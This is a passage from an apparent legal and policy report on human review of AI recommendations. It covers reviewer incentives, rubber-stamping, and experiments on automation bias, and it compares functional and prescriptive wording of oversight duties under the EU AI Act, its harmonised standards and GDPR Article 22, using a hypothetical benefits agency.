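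The model makes two further assumptions that a drafter might relax. The first is that pay can never fall below zero. A penalty of 35 for each approved error would motivate the reviewer as strongly as a reward of 35 for each correct decision, and would cost the employer far less, but few employers could impose a penalty some 140 times the cost of the effort. The second is that pay depends only on whether final decisions are right, which excludes a prize for each AI error the reviewer corrects. In the simple case, a prize of 35 would also produce an effort of 0.7, but the employer would pay it so rarely that it would average about 0.5 per file. At a 0.2% error rate, the prize would have to be 350, but the average would stay the same. However, somebody must then confirm that each override was right. To solve this, Yin and colleagues propose seeding errors whose correct answers the employer already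 knows.

At the benefits agency, the paradox applies to hours as well as pay. The table compares the present system with one that makes a tenth as many errors, with times and catch rates unchanged.

| | 2% of recommendations wrong | 0.2% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per month | 200 | 20 |
| Careful reading for each error found | about 7 hours | about 71 hours |
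| Extra staff time for each additional error corrected, compared with glances | about 7.5 hours | about 75 hours |
| False override rate above which careful checks add more errors than they remove | about 1.4% | about 0.14% |

The last row shows a risk for any legislature that wants equally careful review whatever the quality of the system. With the better system, case handlers with the same false override rate as the knee-scan clinicians would correct 14 errors a month and introduce about 70.

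According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations that find vigilance too expensive may delay adopting the better system, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI and accept occasional failures. Where the law requires a reviewer, an organisation can still rely on the AI in this way by keeping the reviewer and letting the review become a formality.

Knowledge at Wharton advises preferring systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. For example, suppose a confidence figure picked out 1,000 of the agency's files, containing 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations. Carefully checking only those files would take 100 hours and correct 105 errors, or just under an hour per error. Case handlers would then have a much better reason to read the files carefully, even with no change in pay.

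### The recruiter experiment and later tests

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports an earlier experiment on whether people try less hard when the AI is better. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability and ignore everything else. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer.

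Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. Recruiters earned about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The bonus was worth at most about 60 cents for each of the 32 decisions, less than the average recruiter earned in a minute.

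Recruiters with the bad AI spent more time on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI less often than those with the good AI. They also scored significantly higher on the main measure of accuracy, which gave more credit for confident correct answers and less for confident wrong ones. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this advantage.

On the simpler measure of whether the decision was right, the two groups did not differ significantly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the reported results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the bad AI and 74.4% with the good one. The good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. On these figures, recruiters with the good AI were right about ten percentage points less often than if they had always followed its advice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim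 that they followed it too much.

Collins also points out that the instructions varied in more than the accuracy figure. In them, the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have caused the difference. Collins expects the effect on time and effort to replicate, but doubts that the effect on accuracy would. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a retrospective from the AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the 2022 working paper and calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy result.

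A later experiment, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), separates effort from accuracy more cleanly. Paid online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with an AI's probability estimate beside each. They made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. But the drop was too small to cancel the benefit of the information, and showing the AI's full estimate worked better than hiding part of it.

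Participants in that experiment also followed the AI too little, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much, not because they distrusted the AI. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often by copying its answer. The best arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give the rest to people. They estimated that if a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced the GPT-4o of the original experiment, people would still receive some cases, but the combined accuracy would be barely higher than that of the AI alone.

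Professionals can also give AI predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly for this reason.

These results are less of a problem for the acceptance condition than they first appear, because the condition predicts whether someone will make the effort to form their own opinion. A radiologist who has read the scan has already made that effort and only has to decide how to combine two opinions. Someone approving thousands of benefit files may never form an opinion of their own. Together, the experiments give fair support to the prediction that people try less hard when the AI is better or more confident. They give much weaker support to the idea that a worse AI produces better decisions, and a drafter should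 not rely on that idea.

### Unequal blame for following and overriding

In many jobs, a wrong decision has worse consequences for a reviewer who overruled the machine than for one who followed it, although the discussion so far has treated the two as equal. A case handler who approves a wrong refusal has done what the system recommended, while one who overrides a correct refusal and pays someone who isn't entitled to the money is solely responsible for the mistake.

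*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this difference. In one example, a judge can jail a defendant before trial, which is the safe choice, or release them, which is the risky one. Jailing someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime carries a loss of A. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear carries a loss of B. To minimise the expected loss, the judge should release the defendant if the probability of a crime or failure to appear is no more than A/(A + B).

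McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, D, which the judge bears only if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended jail. The limit falls to A/(A + B + D). If all three costs are equal, it drops from 50% to 33%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after considering everything, including the algorithm's recommendation, would release the defendant based on the first two costs alone, but would jail them once the third is added.

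Rational deference stops reviewers from looking for errors, but fear of blame can stop them from acting on an error they have already found. Faster access to files or better displays won't fix that. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that audits and public criticism may deter reviewers from deviating from a recommendation. The reason may also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and may treat the recommendation as the point from which they measure losses. They propose that the algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that reviewers have nothing to deviate from.

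The best evidence they cite from real decisions is Albright's 2023 study of judges setting bail. It isolated the effect of the recommendation itself and found that it changed how judges weighed risks. This fits the model, although the change could have causes other than fear of blame.

Blame may also help to explain why the American judges in Green's survey overrode risk assessments mostly to detain people. If a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, whereas a person wrongly held in jail has no chance to prove the judge wrong. On this view, blame pushes reviewers towards the decision whose mistakes are harder to see, which may or may not be the one the machine recommends. A drafter should therefore ask which of the reviewer's possible errors anyone would discover.

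An organisation's software can also make overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next immigration action for officials to consider. Privacy International, a campaign group that studied documents about the tool, reports that officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials who face heavy targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

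The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents about IPIC, records the Home Office's position. The Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in another system. The regulator accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but its ruling concerned what the Home Office could withhold and did not assess whether the officials' review worked. Privacy International's account could also be right without such targets, because an official under pressure to clear cases still has a reason to avoid extra writing.

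If an explanation took three minutes at the benefits agency, 140 justified overrides would need only seven hours of writing a month, compared with 1,000 hours of reading. The requirement to explain overrides would therefore add little to the work of finding errors. It would matter most in doubtful cases, where the case handler has read the file, leans slightly towards an override and can go home sooner by clicking "approve".

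### What the organisation saves, and whom it can blame

The agency has the same incentives as its case handlers. If a full-time employee works 140 hours a month, careful checks take roughly seven people, while glances take one person one day a week. If an agency bought the AI system to save staff time, it gives up most of that saving when it pays for careful review.

A high hourly target can make case handlers stop reading files, even if nobody tells them to. A careful check takes six minutes, so handlers can't check every file carefully if the target is above ten files an hour. A target of 20 leaves only three minutes for each. Managers who set such a target may believe that they have kept human oversight, because every decision still goes through a person.

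The agency also bears only part of the cost of its errors. It loses money when it wrongly grants a benefit, but when it wrongly refuses one, the claimant loses money and the agency may save some. An agency that looks only at its own budget will compare seven and a half hours of wages with its own average loss per error, and leave out the claimant's loss. Fines and liability can change that comparison.

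Employers may also design jobs around superficial checking. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who always produces good work with high effort, but does so only with probability q with low effort. The employer sees only the result, so it must pay a careful worker at least the difference in effort divided by 1 − q. The paper assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, which widens the difference in effort and raises the pay that careful work requires. The employer may then switch to a low-paid job that demands little, even if careful work would create more value overall. In some cases the employer's profits fall too.

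Employers who keep demanding careful work may have to pay more for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a "free-riding effect": when better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, the worker can extract more pay for making an effort. Both papers are theoretical, and neither is specifically about legally required reviewers. But they suggest that if organisations must employ a reviewer and the review doesn't have to meet any standard of quality, the low-effort job is the cheaper way to comply.

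A reviewer also gives an organisation someone to blame, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The quality of the review hardly matters for this purpose. The case handler is named as the approver whether they spent six minutes or ten seconds on the decision, so the agency can get protection from blame with 28 hours of work a month. In some disputes a superficial review may even suit the agency better, because a case handler who reads carefully and records doubts creates evidence that the agency knew about the problem.

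This is compatible with the idea that following the machine keeps a reviewer safe, because the two claims concern different errors. Most wrong approvals never come to light, and in those cases the reviewer is safer following the recommendation. A few become scandals, and then the organisation looks for someone who should have noticed. The small chance of a scandal adds a little to the reviewer's loss from a wrong approval, β, and so gives the reviewer a slight reason to check. A case handler whose targets leave no time for reading cannot act on that reason, and so carries the risk without being able to reduce it.

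### What the models leave out

Unlike the reviewer in these models, real reviewers often don't know how often the AI is wrong or how good their own judgement is. Most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the AI had broken down, and the fact-checkers overrated their own judgement. Such mistakes can make checking seem either more or less worthwhile than it is. A case handler who thinks the system is wrong 10% of the time, when the true figure is 2%, sees five times as much reason to read each file as there really is.

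Yin and colleagues also assume that all reviewers are alike and that the employer knows how effort affects accuracy. In practice, some reviewers read faster than others, so the same reward or target will persuade only some of them to check.

The most important omission is probably professional pride. Many case handlers want claimants to receive what the law entitles them to, and would read files without a bonus. The acceptance condition can include this as an addition to the reviewer's stake, but it doesn't determine the size of the addition. For pride to be enough on the agency's numbers, correcting one error has to matter to the case handler as much as seven hours of reading when the error rate is 2%. Many conscientious people would accept that if the error would leave a family without income. When the error rate is 0.2%, correcting one error has to matter as much as 71 hours of reading,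 or nearly two working weeks in which every other file is correct.

A Knowledge at Wharton article tells managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This follows from the paradox, but the article does not measure how much attention norms do sustain. *When Thinking Pays Off* reviews research that suggests pride and pay are hard to separate. In one study of online workers, the effect of money on effort depended on how interesting they found the task. In another, working with AI often improved people's performance but could also undermine their own motivation. An employer cannot assume that staff who were conscientious before the system arrived will remain so.

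The pay models also treat the reviewer's skill as fixed, although people lose skills they do not use. Building on work by Singh and colleagues, *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to stay able to work without the AI. The share is g/(f × p + g), where p is the AI's failure rate, f is how fast people learn from its failures and g is how fast their skill fades. As p falls towards zero, the share rises towards 100%, because a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from. If f and g were equal, a system that was wrong 2% of the time would require people to work on 98% of cases themselves. For radiology, the paper estimates that the share is above 90%.

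The exact share depends on rates that are hard to measure, and the effect would disappear if people learned as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. But if skill does fade, the acceptance condition changes over time. Case handlers who only glance at files for several years become worse at judging them, so P_H falls, and accepting the AI's answer becomes the better choice even for those who would now be willing to read the files.

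## Choosing between functional and prescriptive wording

If neither a case handler nor the agency gains by careful checking, both have a reason to do only the minimum the law requires, and the law's wording determines what that minimum is. Legal scholars have compared ways of wording duties for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and much of their work also applies to human oversight of AI.

### Who settles what a duty means

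Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by when they get their content. With a rule, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator settles it afterwards, when judging what somebody did. (Technical standards, which engineers write, are a different thing.)

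Because rules settle the details in advance, they usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Suppose a legislature needs 600 hours of work to write a rule on how thoroughly a case handler must check a file. Under a standard, each agency that uses an AI system would instead need 40 hours of legal advice to guess what a court would require. The rule is then cheaper if there are more than 15 such agencies, even without counting the cost of litigation. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law intends if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them, which also favours rules.

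This comparison assumes that the regulator and the organisation know the same things about costs. In practice, the benefits agency knows far better than an inspector how long its files take to check. If the standard is "reasonable" checking, the agency can exaggerate the burden to justify doing less.

Functional and prescriptive duties do not correspond exactly to standards and rules. Lawmakers can settle the content of either kind of duty in advance or leave it to be decided later, as these examples for the agency show.

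| | Content settled in advance | Content settled later |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | Reviewers must correct at least half of the system's wrong recommendations | Oversight must minimise wrongful refusals |
| **Prescriptive** | No case handler may receive more than eight files an hour | A case handler must examine each file with reasonable care |

Functional duties can be precise, though their critics often consider only vague ones. A functional duty that specifies a number is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and an inspector with the right data can apply it without interpretation. Most of Article 14(4) of the AI Act is functional and leaves its content to be settled later, so organisations must do much of the work of determining what it means.

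### Results, acts and plans

The American regulation scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-author David Lazer use a different classification in a 2003 article on management-based regulation. They sort duties by the stage of an organisation's work at which the law intervenes. Performance-based regulation specifies the result the organisation must achieve. Means-based regulation, which they call technology-based, specifies the equipment it must use or the acts it must perform. Management-based regulation requires the organisation to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. For example, food safety law often requires a producer to identify the points where contamination could occur and plan a control for each.

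Performance-based duties are functional and means-based duties are prescriptive. Management-based duties mix the two, because the law prescribes the planning but lets the organisation choose the measures. Such a duty might require the benefits agency to work out which claims its AI system gets wrong most often, decide how to check them and review the plan every year.

Coglianese and Lazer recommend performance-based regulation where the regulator can measure results, and means-based regulation where it cannot but the organisations are similar. They recommend management-based regulation, which requires organisations to write their own plans, where results are hard to measure and organisations differ too much for one set of instructions. Many uses of AI fit that last description. But a plan's success depends on the organisation's willingness to carry it out, and an agency that saves most of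 its reviewers' time by letting them glance at files has little reason to plan a more careful review.

Article 14(4) does not fit any of the three categories well, because it lists abilities rather than measured results and does not require a plan or specific actions by reviewers.

### Six questions for a drafter

These two accounts suggest most of the questions in the table. The question about rubber-stamping comes from the incentives that reviewers and their employers face.

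| Question | Favours functional wording | Favours prescriptive wording | The benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| How varied are the uses? | Many different tasks | One task, done much the same way everywhere | Prescriptive |
| How fast does the technology change? | Fast | Slowly | Functional |
| Can anyone measure the result? | Yes, at a bearable cost | No | Functional, if someone pays for the measurement |
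| Who knows best how to reach it? | The organisation | The regulator | Mostly functional |
| How often does the situation recur? | Rarely | Often | Prescriptive |
| How strong is the pull to rubber-stamp? | Strong, and someone measures the result | Strong, and an inspector can see only acts | Depends on measurement |

The variety of uses explains much of the wording of Article 14, which has to cover both medical devices and credit scoring. No minimum review time per case could suit both. A law that covers only benefit claims can be far more specific.

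The pace of change matters because a number that suits one system may not suit its successor. If a new version of the agency's system made a tenth as many errors, a six-minute rule would require ten times as much review time for each error found, and the legislature might take years to amend the rule.

The agency understands its files, but a regulator that has read the research on automation bias may know more about how reviewers fail. A sensible law might let the agency decide which files to read closely but forbid it to rely on a warning about automation bias as its only safeguard.

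The last two questions can support opposite choices. A situation that recurs often favours a detailed rule, because lawmakers write it once and people apply it thousands of times. But when a task recurs thousands of times and almost every output is correct, reviewers also have the strongest reason to approve without reading. They can then perform a list of required acts instead of checking the output. A strong incentive to approve without reading is therefore a reason to choose functional wording if someone measures the results. Otherwise, it is a reason to choose prescriptive wording, since an organisation can declare a vague duty met without doing anything, whereas a required act at least takes time and leaves a record.

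Incentives can also favour prescriptive wording for a rare decision, even though rarity favours leaving room for judgement. An organisation seldom has to decide whether to stop a malfunctioning system, but a manager who would have to explain the lost output has a strong reason to keep the system running. A fixed trigger, such as a halt when complaints double within a week, may therefore be safer than a duty to stop "where appropriate".

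Crootof and colleagues describe an American case in which the incentive to follow an algorithm came from outside the organisation. Many states require doctors or pharmacists to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. The company that produces the score insisted that it was not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. Yet a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so a law that only preserved the doctor's freedom to decide would change little.

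They make a similar point about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, writing that its "broadly functional" oversight requirements would not have been a problem if the Act had corrected for bad incentives. The draft only required organisations using a high-risk system (deployers) to follow the provider's instructions on oversight. The final Act improves on this in one respect, because Article 26 gives deployers duties of their own towards reviewers. The Act still doesn't directly address what reviewers or deployers gain by approving.

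### Three American regimes

Detailed law on how people work with complex machines is older than the debate about AI. Crootof and colleagues compare three US regimes using the rules as they stood in 2022, so a drafter borrowing the rules' wording should start from the current Code of Federal Regulations.

The railway rules are the most prescriptive. For systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident, the Federal Railroad Administration tells designers to keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. The system must also give enough warning before the operator has to act, and explain what it has done and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours and must put urgent information in the centre of the field of view. Some of these criteria are mandatory, while others are only for designers to consider. The rules specify the equipment in detail but not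 how often operators must respond correctly. However, they call for companies to record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience. A provider of a benefits system could do the same by stating the catch rate on which its safety case depends.

The nuclear rules are much shorter. Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, certain applicants for a permit to build a reactor have had to submit a control room design that reflects the state of the art in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They must also show that they will set up a programme to improve plant procedures, including those for emergencies and operator training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the detail in other documents, mainly a 563-page set of guidelines that covers displays, alarms and how operators interact with automation. Because the regulation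 itself sets the aim and the need for approval, the Commission can revise the detailed guidelines without amending it.

For some moderate-risk medical devices, such as chest compression machines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to test whether the design and labelling allow the intended users to operate the device effectively. The FDA's guidance is more general than the nuclear guidelines. The agency advises that an interface should be "logical and intuitive to use", and asks manufacturers to consider conditions such as dim light, noise or a moving vehicle. The regulation specifies what manufacturers must test but not how they must design the device, which suits products that many kinds of people use in many settings.

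The FDA's approach comes closest of the three to what AI oversight needs, because it tests whether people can do what the design requires of them. But a test before sale shows what users can do while someone is watching. A case handler who catches 70% of errors in a usability laboratory may catch 5% six months later, when working to a target of 20 files an hour.

Crootof and colleagues call all three regimes successful, though they argue mainly from the design of the rules, not from accident figures. They also warn that the regimes govern dangerous equipment, for which heavy regulation is easier to justify, and that some of it is not automated. Each regime has an expert agency that either sets requirements directly or can refuse a product. Under the AI Act, by contrast, most providers of Annex III systems, including systems for public benefits, assess their own compliance. A functional duty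 is riskier in that setting because the same organisation decides what the duty means and whether it has met it.

### The EU's mixture of law, technical standards and guidance

The EU combines functional law with more prescriptive technical standards. The European Commission traces this method to 1985 in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Since then, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards bodies.

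The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard, and their experts draft it by consensus. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another method, but must itself show that the method satisfies the law. In practice, this gives a functional duty a prescriptive version that is optional but safer to follow.

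Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for the AI Act in 2021. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the *Official Journal* had listed it, according to the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es (*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

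#### The draft standard on oversight

The standard on human oversight is further behind. The committee first planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in *prEN 18229-1* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), but CEN's current version is subtitled "Logging". That draft has been at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment, since 28 May 2026, and gives no presumption of conformity.

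Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. Its contents list goes beyond Article 14, with clauses on how quickly a person must be able to react, what to do when nobody could react in time, and overloaded reviewers. It separates the powers to disregard, override and reverse an output, which Article 14 names in a single phrase. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it.

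The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. The agency's arrangement, in which nothing takes effect until a case handler approves it, does not clearly fit any of these categories. Separate clauses on remote biometric identification do provide for this kind of prior approval, and for ways to keep the two human verifiers independent of each other.

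DIN describes the standard as sector-neutral and mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That limits how prescriptive it can be about benefit claims. The international draft ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which appears in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers the same subject, but an international standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity under the Act.

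#### Official guidance

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus changed the Act's timetable. The guide still refers to prEN 18229-1 as the coming standard on oversight.

The guide is more prescriptive than the article. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and discourages arrangements where people can only reverse decisions afterwards. In one example, which closely resembles the benefits agency, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official has to validate each amount against the family's economic and social circumstances. AESIA doesn't discuss how long that would take or why the official would do it carefully.

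To deal with automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, so that the deployer can see whether reviewers notice. It would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause harm. The guide ends by listing 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare. Twenty-four concern how the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and cybersecurity. One describes the forced error mode, but none records how reviewers performed in it.

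The Commission's 2026 guidance covers which systems are high-risk, a question that comes before how to word the oversight requirement. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission opened a consultation on 19 May after missing a February deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) is one of three documents in the set. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that a system can be high-risk even when humans are involved. The benefits agency therefore cannot avoid the Act on the grounds that case handlers are involved. The drafts do not specify how well the case handlers must check the system's output.

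### What to leave to standards bodies

The argument for delegating is strongest for technical detail. Few legislators would want to vote on details such as the number of colours in a display, and engineers can revise a standard sooner than a parliament can amend a law. Providers who dislike the standard can use another method. The Commission also keeps some control. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it reported that seven of its officials follow the AI committee as observers and that it had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its publication.

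The strongest objections concern who writes the standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The group had asked for them earlier, and the Commission's services answered that they held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The Commission described standard-setting as private, "market driven and consensus-based". It may refuse a standard that falls short of the law but may not otherwise interfere with the technical content.

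The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Access is also a problem because DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20, which is little for a software firm but may deter a claimant who wants to know what the law expects of the agency.

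Two limits matter more for oversight than the makeup of the committee. The first is that some open questions are not technical. Engineers can say how to measure a catch rate, but whether correcting one more benefit decision is worth seven and a half hours of publicly funded work is a political question. The second is a related doubt that Crootof and colleagues raise about fundamental rights. People disagree about what fairness requires, and no reviewer or test can settle that disagreement.

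The other limit is that the standards will not cover the deployer's conduct, which is the main source of the problem. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but not Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. A provider can follow the finished standard fully and still sell the system to an agency that gives its case handlers three minutes per file. The draft has clauses on measures for deployers to carry out, but these cover what the provider should specify, and the agency still decides how many people to hire. A drafter can reasonably leave displays, override functions and test methods to the standards bodies, but the law should set the reviewer's purpose, the acceptable level of error and the deployer's staffing.

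### Two clauses for the benefits agency

The answers for the agency pull in both directions, so it is worth drafting both kinds of duty. Each of these clauses binds the agency as deployer, and Article 26 leaves room for further duties on deployers in national law. A functional clause could read:

> Human review shall correct at least half of the AI system's wrong recommendations in each quarter and correct more errors than it introduces. The agency shall choose the means and have an independent body measure the result.

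A prescriptive clause could read:

> No recommendation shall take effect until a trained case handler has examined the claim and its supporting documents and recorded the document the decision is based on. The agency shall not assign a case handler more than eight recommendations an hour.

A limit of eight files an hour allows seven and a half minutes for each, enough to check the file for six minutes, complete the record and pause briefly. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 recommendations a month would take 1,250 hours, or about nine full-time staff. An inspector could confirm the limit from staffing records and the system's logs. Case handlers would correct 140 errors a month if they used the time to read, but only ten if they glanced at each file and waited, and they would comply with the limit in both cases.

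Glancing at every file fails the functional clause because it corrects only 5% of errors. But the agency wouldn't have to read every file carefully. The confidence figure described earlier picks out 1,000 files that contain 150 of the errors. Checking those files carefully and glancing at the other 9,000 would take 125 hours and correct about 107 errors, just over half of the total.

The agency would then have no reason to go further. About 93 wrong recommendations would remain uncorrected each month, compared with 60 if case handlers read everything. Correcting the extra 33 or so under the prescriptive clause would take another 1,125 hours, or roughly 35 hours each. A legislature might decide that this is too much time, or that it is worth spending to keep a family from being wrongly refused support, but it should make that choice knowingly when it picks the percentage.

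The functional clause also depends on measuring the catch rate. A random sample of 1,000 recommendations would contain only about 20 wrong ones, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 70%. If the system made a tenth as many errors, the sample would contain about two. It would be just as easy to check compliance with the prescriptive clause for this better system, but complying would still take 1,250 hours a month and would now correct at most 14 errors.

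A drafter could join the clauses by making the workload limit the default and lifting it once an independent test shows that review meets the functional target. As with the EU's presumption of conformity, the agency could either follow the prescribed method or prove that another one works. This would give the agency an incentive to measure the catch rate, since a good result could save more than 1,000 staff hours a month. The same saving would tempt the agency to look for a lenient tester, so someone else should choose the tester. The exemption should also lapse whenever the provider changes the system, because a catch rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

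## How functional duties are met on paper only

The functional clause for the benefits agency sets a target and requires an outside body to measure the result. Most functional duties in force do neither, so an organisation can comply on paper while its reviewers only glance at files.

### How review becomes a formality

Suppose the law required only that the agency's human review be "meaningful". Until a court interprets the word, the agency's lawyers could argue in good faith that six minutes of reading qualifies, or that ten seconds with a summary does if the case handler has the training and authority to disagree.

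The agency then has to pay for the staff time that its interpretation of the duty requires, and having reviewers only glance at recommendations saves about 972 staff hours a month. The agency can adopt the less demanding interpretation without anyone deciding to break the law, because a manager who sees trained staff approving each recommendation can sincerely believe that the review is meaningful.

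Nobody outside the agency can correct that belief. An inspector who asked for evidence would receive a policy, training records, a picture of the override button and a log of 10,000 approvals by named people. These would look much the same whether case handlers caught 70% of the errors or 5%.

A court or regulator usually looks more closely only after a complaint, and few claimants have grounds to make one. For example, a family wrongly refused a benefit receives a letter from a case handler. They may appeal and win without anyone asking how long the handler spent on the file.

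Slow enforcement makes the cheaper interpretation of the duty even more attractive. The Dutch data protection authority took about six years to fine Uber over automated decisions. Over six years, the agency would save about 70,000 staff hours by glancing instead of checking carefully, and would leave uncorrected about 9,400 errors that careful checks would have caught. If regulators caught one such agency in ten, the fine would have to exceed the wages for 700,000 hours for careful checking to be cheaper.

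### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

Data protection law has the longest record of oversight duties being met only on paper. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. These exceptions come with safeguards, which can include the right to have a human step in.

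This wording has the loophole that Green criticised. An organisation that can show it has a reviewer avoids both the restriction and the safeguards, no matter how many errors the reviewer misses.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the term for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does. They think the vast majority of AI systems in use probably don't count as "solely automated". That is a guess, but the incentive they describe, to include a human so that a system escapes rules for solely automated ones, is real. They note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

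European data protection authorities tried to close the gap with guidelines. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (AP, 2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes their main points. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must also consider all the relevant data.

The Dutch authority concedes that nobody has fully defined "meaningful". Its draft guidelines offer questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, and warn against treating them as a checklist. In one example, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells both its reviewers and the designers of its algorithm not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. With that incentive, the reviewers could have every power and skill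 the guidelines ask for and still fail to protect policyholders.

### What the courts added

Courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough. In 2020, drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed suspected fraud before it permanently deactivated drivers' accounts. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. In the parallel case, it ordered Ola to give drivers information about automated decisions that affected them.

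In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor credit score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. If the bank could also show that an employee made the final choice, neither organisation would count as having made an automated decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed that gap in December 2023 by holding that the credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even if the person affected never invokes it. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies the same logic to the bank's employees, saying that their involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it rests on real deliberation and is not "pretended".

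"Draws strongly" is still a broad standard. Agreement with the system does not show whether the standard applies, because even careful case handlers at the benefits agency would follow the system in nearly 99% of cases. A court would have to find out how the case handlers reached their decisions, and the agency would hold most of the evidence.

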